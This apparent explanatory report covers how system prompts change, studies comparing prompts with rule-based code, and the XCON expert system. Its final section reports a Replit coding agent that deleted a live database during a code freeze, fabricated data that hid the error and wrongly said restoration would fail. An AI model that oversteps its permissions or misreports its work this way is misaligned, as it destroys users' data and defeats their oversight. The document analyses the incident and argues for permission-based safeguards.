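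Anthropic knew the old rule would sometimes be wrong, since complicated code may need a long comment and some users want more documentation. It accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. Anthropic says newer models make better decisions about comments, so the rule now does more harm than good. The rule also conflicted with other instructions. In records of its employees' sessions, Anthropic found single requests in which one instruction called for documentation "as appropriate" and another forbade comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the conflict to do so.

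The 80% figure overstates how much guidance was removed. Anthropic moved some of it, such as the instructions for reviewing code, into separate files that the model opens only when it needs them. Other instructions went into the descriptions of individual tools. The model can still receive this text, but not on every request. This should help if long prompts are difficult mainly because too many rules apply at once.

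The finding of no measurable loss also depends on what the evaluations measure. Weeks of testing found no regression from Claude Code's word limit, until Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and found one. Some of the old rules guarded against rare disasters such as deleted files, which evaluations are even less likely to catch. If a model wrongly deletes files in one session out of 10,000, an evaluation with 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Anthropic's result is good evidence that the rules no longer improved typical coding work, but weaker evidence that none of them still prevented rare accidents.

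Anthropic now also advises against giving the newest models examples of tool use, because examples limit what the models try. In the trials in which examples helped models classify messages, the examples supplied information that the models lacked. But an example of a tool call mostly shows one way to do something that a capable model can work out from a well-designed tool.

### Changes between published prompts

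Outsiders can compare versions of a system prompt when companies publish them or users extract them. *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities* (Breunig, 2025) compares the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The Claude 3.7 prompt contained several "hot-fixes", short instructions against well-known mistakes, such as telling the model to think step by step when counting letters. The Claude 4 prompt had none of them, but the new model still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. Breunig infers that Anthropic first patches a problem in the prompt and then trains the next model to avoid it.

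The Claude 4 prompt also had a new hot-fix that told Claude never to open a reply by praising the user's question. Breunig thinks Anthropic added it in response to the GPT-4o incident a month earlier, when it was too late to train the model differently. This is plausible, but Breunig could see only the model's prompts and answers, not its training.

The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison found that the rule was gone in Opus 4.7, and presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. In September 2026 the rule appeared in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, with the explanation that such words sound disingenuous. Breunig calls this a regression, and concludes that training removes some habits for good and others only for a time. But Opus and Fable are different lines of models, so the habit may have arisen separately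 in each.

The table shows some of the changes that Breunig (2026) identified between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*.

| Subject | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | None in reports or explanations unless the user asks for a list | Allowed when they help clarity; no formatting in personal chats |
| Number of searches and other tool calls | 1 for a single fact, 3–5 for medium tasks, 5–10 for deeper research | As many as a good answer needs, and no more |
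| Financial details that count as sensitive | A short list | A longer list, with exceptions such as rent and bills |
| Encouraging users to keep talking | Several rules against it | Rules removed |
| "Honestly" and similar words | No rule | Avoid them |

Breunig blames the first rule for some of the bad writing in Fable 5 and Opus 5, which he says write "in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets". The models still produced short, disconnected points, but packed them into dense paragraphs. If he is right, the rule changed the form of the error without removing it. This is one reader's judgement of style, and he did not test the models without the rule.

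The numbers for searches may have become harmful because newer models follow instructions more literally. Breunig suggests this literalness may explain a wider complaint that instructions written for older models work badly with Fable 5 and Opus 5. One reviewer's instructions for making presentations gave terrible results with Fable, but the results were much better after he deleted a good part of the instructions.

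Willison found that Fable 5.1's prompt also gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics, which covers cases such as a user who pastes in a song one line at a time. A better model can judge how many searches a question needs, but it can't work out whether Anthropic wants to store the amount of a user's rent or how strictly the company wants to treat lyrics, because the company has to decide these things. We should therefore expect rules that make up for poor judgement to disappear as models improve, and rules that record a company's decisions to remain.

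The deletion of the rules against encouraging users to keep talking is harder to classify. Breunig suggests that the rules may have made conversations end too abruptly or reduced product use. It isn't possible to tell from the prompts alone which was the reason, or whether Anthropic had moved the behaviour into training.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI made a similar move from rules to judgement in October 2026, when it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI uses the Spec as a standard in training and evaluation, not as a system prompt, so a change to it can eventually affect the weights. OpenAI says an earlier version had sections on a warm and empathetic conversational style and on formatting. The revision retires most of the detailed style guidance, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports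 that style should now adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

The leaked GPT-4o prompt also contained an instruction to adapt to the user's preferences. To guard against the same result, the new Spec directs the model, by default, to approach questions objectively, without guessing what the user would like to hear, and to take a side only if explicitly asked. Whether a model can adapt its tone to users without also adapting its opinions depends on its training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

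People can also disagree about which rules concern only style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the revision also dropped sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. He regards these as more than stylistic preferences and would have given them greater weight.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

Reports from deployed systems are useful for finding effects that nobody predicted. OpenAI could trace the goblins to the Nerdy personality because it had records of real use, including the 2.5% of responses that came from that setting. A laboratory test of ChatGPT with its default settings would have missed those responses. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. If a prompt made a model slightly worse at explaining medical risks, there would be no such word to search for, and users might never notice.

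The reports are much weaker evidence of how large an effect was. Comparing the weeks before and after a prompt change also picks up the effects of new models, bug fixes and shifts in what users ask for. To measure what a prompt did, a company would have to randomly assign conversations to the old and new versions and compare outcomes it had chosen in advance. Those outcomes would have to include the quality of the work as well as users' approval, as the GPT-4o test showed. None of the published accounts of these incidents includes such a comparison of prompts.

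The companies also decide what becomes public and how to explain it. Outsiders could see Grok's posts and Claude Code's poor results, which pressured both companies to respond. xAI had an interest in blaming old code instead of its model. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts but not the tool descriptions that accompany them, so even careful comparisons such as Willison's cover only part of the text the model receives.

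We can't tell from these cases how often prompt changes go wrong, because public accounts rarely mention changes that worked. In three of the cases (GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Code), a company's staff blamed a prompt at least in part. Three failures would be a rate of 10% if the three companies had made 30 prompt changes between them, and 0.1% if they had made 3,000. Either figure could also be too low, because the count leaves out failures that nobody noticed or reported.

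## Studies of developers: prompts compared with rule-based software

Most prompts are for products much smaller than ChatGPT or Claude Code, and many of the people who write them learned to program first. They are used to rule-based software, in which a programmer writes explicit conditions and actions in code. Developers now use prompts for some of the same tasks. A shop's refund policy is a simple example, because a developer could write it as code or as a prompt.

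### One refund rule, written twice

Suppose the policy is "refund only within 30 days, never above 200 dollars". In the programming language Python, the rule could look like this:

```python
def may_refund(purchase_date, today, amount):
    days = (today - purchase_date).days
    return days <= 30 and amount <= 200
```

The function returns True if both conditions hold and False otherwise. To write the policy as a prompt, the developer only has to paste the sentence into the shop chatbot's system prompt.

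The definition of Python fixes what the code means. Because <= includes the limit, the developer can know without running the function that it allows a refund on day 30 but not on day 31. The sentence in the prompt doesn't specify whether the 30 days start at purchase or at delivery, or whether a customer who paid $250 gets $200 or nothing. Training has given the model some tendency to interpret the sentence one way, but the developer has to test the model to find out which, and the next model may interpret it differently. Writing code forces the developer to choose an answer, though not necessarily the right one. This function gives the $250 customer nothing, which is a mistake if the owner meant to cap the refund.

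If the shop raises the limit to $250, the developer changes one number in the code, which affects only requests for more than $200 and at most $250. The same edit to the prompt changes text the model uses to compute every answer, so it could alter a reply about delivery times. It probably won't, but the developer has to test the new prompt to find out.

Testing also gives developers less certainty about a prompt than about a function. Four tests of the function, at 30 and 31 days and at $200 and $200.01, confirm that both limits are correct, and reading the code shows that nothing else affects the result. Tests of the prompt give a statistical estimate. If the chatbot refuses all 300 ineligible requests in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it wrongly grants fewer than about 1% of such requests. But this holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and customers who want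 money have a reason to try requests the developer didn't test. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a customer who starts 50 independent conversations has about a 40% chance of getting a forbidden refund.

Neither version handles every unforeseen case well. A customer who asks for two refunds of $150 on one order passes the function's check both times, because the function checks each request separately. It also applies the same rule to a lamp that catches fire on day 31 as to one the customer no longer wants. A language model may detect that the two refunds total $300, or that a fire hazard needs a person's attention, even without a rule for either. It may also make an exception for a customer with a sad story when the business owner would have refused.

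The prompt is clearly better at interpreting what customers write. Suppose that on 18 December 2026 a customer says she bought a lamp "the Saturday before Thanksgiving". The function can't use that phrase because it needs a date. A model can work out that she means 21 November, 27 days earlier. A programmer could add rules for public holidays, but those rules wouldn't cover customers who mention birthdays, paydays or the week of the big storm.

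### Why identical prompts can give different answers

The function always gives the same result for the same three values, but a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that a graphics chip's cores finish their work, and therefore add numbers, in an unpredictable order. It points out that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time. The software that computes a model's answers rarely lets the cores add to a shared total as they finish.

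The variation comes from batch size, which affects how the cores divide the work. When a batch has many requests, each core can take one and add up its numbers alone. When it has few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a single request's sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. The two methods round at different points. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same batches again, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

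The company tested Qwen3-235B with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The 1,000 answers first diverged on the physicist's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". Both are correct, but in a conversation about a refund, the two tokens with nearly equal probability might be "yes" and "no".

Removing this variation makes the software slower. In one test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with a partly tuned deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. With that option, two training runs of Qwen3 8B produced identical curves.

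Determinism would still not give the refund prompt a defined meaning. A defined meaning would let the developer work out the correct answer from the rule itself. With a deterministic chatbot, the same text would always get the same answer, but "Can I return this?" and "can i return this" are different texts, and one could get a yes and the other a no every time. Code can have a defined meaning without being deterministic. The shop could write a program that picks one refund in 20 at random for a manual check. Its choices would vary, but everyone could agree on what it is supposed to do. Determinism would make the chatbot's errors easier to reproduce and study, but the chatbot might misapply the policy in the same way every time.

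### How people write and change prompts

In an early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) had ten people without AI expertise design chatbots by writing prompts. According to a summary by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, the participants tried changes as they occurred to them, did little systematic testing and wrote prompts that didn't generalize. Models were much weaker then, and beginners might have had similar trouble with code.

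Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 people with more experience. Half had been programming for at least eight and a half years, and half had written ten or more prompts for use in software. In the 45-minute interviews, 17 opened a recent prompt and explained how they had developed it.

Even with experience, the developers found the models hard to predict. Eleven said they weren't always confident they understood how a model would respond to their prompt. Eight described regressions, often because the model stopped following old requirements after they added new ones. Six fixed errors by trying more or less random changes, because they couldn't pause the model and inspect each step as they would with code. One said two changes that worked well separately could produce terrible results together. Another reported that a minor update to the model "broke almost everything".

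The developers also disagreed about basic advice. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to improve the results, while three avoided them because they thought the model would copy the examples too closely. One developer who wanted simpler explanations of code asked for explanations a sixth grader could understand. These were too long, so the developer added that sixth graders don't like reading, and the model wrote shorter ones.

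These are recollections from a small sample, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and the study had no comparison group writing ordinary code. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but they think wording will still matter because natural language is ambiguous.

Records of real projects don't depend on developers' memories. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 changed prompts in 243 public Python projects up to August 2024. They chose projects with at least ten contributors and six months of active development. Developers added components, such as instructions or examples, more than three times as often as they removed them (440 additions and 129 removals). This is consistent with developers adding a line for every new error.

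Programmers usually save a change with a short message describing it. Of 931 such messages, 204 (22%) mentioned the prompt, and only 62 (7%) gave any detail. Most of those that mentioned the prompt were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Developers deciding whether an odd line is safe to delete will therefore often find no record of why it was added.

A language model flagged 205 changes that might have made a prompt contradict itself, and the researchers confirmed 15. That is about 1% of all the changes studied, though the model may have missed others. In one case, a developer reduced the number of lines of code to write at a time from 400 to 150, but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. Programmers avoid this mistake in code by storing a number once and referring to it by name. Developers can do the same in a prompt with a placeholder that software fills in, but only 34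 of the 1,463 individual edits replaced fixed text with a placeholder.

Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to check whether prompt changes did what their developers intended. They could run the old and new prompts in only seven of the 101 projects with documented changes. Many of the others had no tests for the parts that used a model, or they depended on user input and outside services that the researchers couldn't reconstruct. The new prompt worked as intended in four of the seven projects, made no difference in two and had an unintended effect in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The study also didn't measure how well the same developers tested and documented their code, so it can't show that they were more careless with prompts than with code.

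Studies from 2026 suggest that these practices have changed slowly. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, 2026) summarizes a workshop whose participants found that developers still often create and change prompts informally, with little support for evaluating them or tracking their history. People who attend a workshop on prompt engineering are especially likely to see a need for more of it, but *Prompt Coach* (2026) found similar weaknesses in individual skill. The professional developers in that study wrote clear requests but tended to leave out constraints and unusual cases. Their prompts improved after an hour with an AI tutor. However, the judge that scored the prompts used the same model and setup as the tutor's evaluator, so the developers may partly have learned what that judge scores highly.

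Companies now use prompts to do much of what settings files or code once did. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the text specified how the product should operate, and relatively little concerned values or refusals. A comparison with prompts that vendors published themselves supported this finding.

Programmers also write standing instructions for coding agents and store them with the code. *Agent READMEs* (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) covers one popular type and reports that developers often mention code quality but give comparatively little attention to security. The files can go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining them like configuration, and describes a file from its author's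 systems that contained three inconsistent counts of its contents.

It is unclear how much these files help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 with and without them. The files could change what the agents did, but they never turned a near miss into a success. With 15 to 17 tasks and three runs of each, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than 30 percentage points. It also used general-purpose files written by developers, so a file with a fact the agent needs and can't work out might still help.

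### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The refund prompt doesn't tell the chatbot to be polite or to mention that the customer could exchange the lamp, but the model may do both by default. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how far developers can rely on such defaults when models explain code, give travel advice and write product descriptions. For each task, they assembled 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas, keeping only those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and programs or model judges checked the answers against all 20. The model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

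In 41% of cases, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of their answers. This happened in 71% of cases for format requirements but only 23% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about bad weather. Developers are also poor at guessing which requirements they need to state. The models met 65% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt left them out, so much of that text was probably unnecessary.

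Behavior that a developer never asked for in the prompt can disappear when the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 70B. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to write answers that were easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable answers would have had no reason to test for them.

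Models follow requirements less reliably as a prompt states more of them. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Yang and colleagues therefore had a program search for the best set of requirements to state. On Llama, this raised average compliance by 3.8% and made the prompts more than 40% shorter.

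The shorter prompt relies more on the model's defaults, which makes the next update riskier. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt, testing all of them whenever the prompt or model changes, and restoring any line that has become necessary. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may meet more requirements unprompted. But a better model can still have different defaults, so the argument for keeping the tests doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

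Ordinary code has unstated requirements too. The refund function takes an amount without a currency, so it would reject a refund of 5,000 yen, even though that is worth far less than $200. A language model would probably take the yen sign into account. But the function's mistake will stay the same until someone edits the code, while a model's default can change even if the shop changes nothing.

### Rule-based systems were hard to maintain as well

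An expert system is a better comparison for a long prompt than a three-line function, which is an easy case for code. Expert systems are programs that apply many rules written down from the knowledge of specialists. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes one of the best known, a program also named R1 and later called XCON. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to configure orders for its VAX computers. The program took a customer's order and produced diagrams of a working system.

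According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job before turning to XCON. By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and it was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. XCON still made errors despite its explicit rules. If that accuracy applied to all the orders, it got between 1,600 and 4,000 wrong.

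XCON had about 750 rules when DEC first received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that seven years later it had 6,200, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. The system still performed well but was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

Rules in such a system interact because one rule's action can make another rule's condition true. Rules can also conflict. Suppose the shop adds "if the customer is a member, allow 60 days" and "if the item was on sale, allow 14 days". For a member with a sale item, the result may depend on which rule the program applies last. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs, too many to check by hand, although most pairs never affect the same case. An edit to a large rule base may therefore have effects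 far from the rule that was changed, much like an edit to a prompt.

Engineers of a rule-based system may struggle to decide what the rules should be, but they have the important advantage of being able to find out which rule caused an error. They can run the same order again and list every rule the program applied, in sequence. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is to remove one line at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, and measuring each line's average effect takes many runs.

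A language model also makes many rules unnecessary. XCON's developers had to write down every fact about computer parts that the program needed, whereas a model has learned a great deal about lamps, holidays and complaints before anyone writes a prompt. Code therefore has its greatest advantage when the rules are few and exact, and a prompt has its greatest advantage when a full set of rules would take thousands of lines and still leave gaps.

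### Letting the model interpret and the code decide

The shop can combine the two. When the customer writes about the lamp from the Saturday before Thanksgiving, the model finds the order she probably means and fills in a form with the order number and her reason for the return. Ordinary code checks that the order exists and belongs to her. It then takes the price and purchase date from the shop's records, adds any earlier refunds on the order, and runs the refund function. If the result is True, the code sends the payment. The model then writes the reply.

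In this design, no wording in the conversation can produce a refund above $200 or after day 30 if the code is correct and the model has no other way to make a payment. The developer doesn't need to know how often the model would have obeyed the policy. The code can also check the format of the form. One developer interviewed by Liang and colleagues had a program that broke when another model formatted its output differently. A format check would have caught the bad output, and the software could then have asked the model to try again.

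The model can still pick the wrong order, and the code would then apply the policy to the wrong purchase, so the software should show the customer the order and ask her to confirm it. The model could also write "your refund is on its way" after the code has refused the payment. The shop can prevent some of these false promises by having the code insert a fixed sentence that states the decision and letting the model write only the rest.

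Code can enforce only conditions that a program can check, and a program can't reliably tell whether a reply is kind or whether a burnt lamp deserves an exception. For unusual cases, the shop can let the model pass a request to an employee but not approve it. If the model misjudges a request, it then wastes some of the employee's time but doesn't cost the shop a refund. The shop still has to maintain the code, and if it writes a rule for every rare situation, it will end up with a small version of XCON. Code is therefore best suited to rules that are easy to check and would be expensive to break.

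### An instruction and a permission

An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when an instruction is the only safeguard. Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted the company's live database anyway. It then fabricated data, which hid the error, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

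When Lemkin asked what happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate an explanation that a person might plausibly give, whether or not it matches the computation that led to the deletion. The agent might have misread the freeze instruction, or other text in a long session might have outweighed it.

Lemkin's instruction could only make the deletion less likely, whereas restricting the agent's database permissions would have prevented it. A database server checks each command against the rights of the account that sends it. If the agent's account had no right to delete live data, the server would have rejected the command, whatever the prompt contained and however the model interpreted it.

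After the incident, Replit mostly made changes of this stronger kind. Tom's Hardware reports that its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and announced a planning-only mode. That mode offers more protection if the software withholds the tools for changing anything than if it only adds an instruction to the prompt.

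The deletion was also a failure of ordinary software design. Programmers separated test data from live data long before language models existed, because people also delete data by mistake. A single incident can't show how often agents ignore a code freeze.

Restricting permissions also limits useful work, because an agent that can't change the live database can't repair it. As a compromise, the software can hold each destructive command until a person approves it, but this protects the data only if that person reads the command first.
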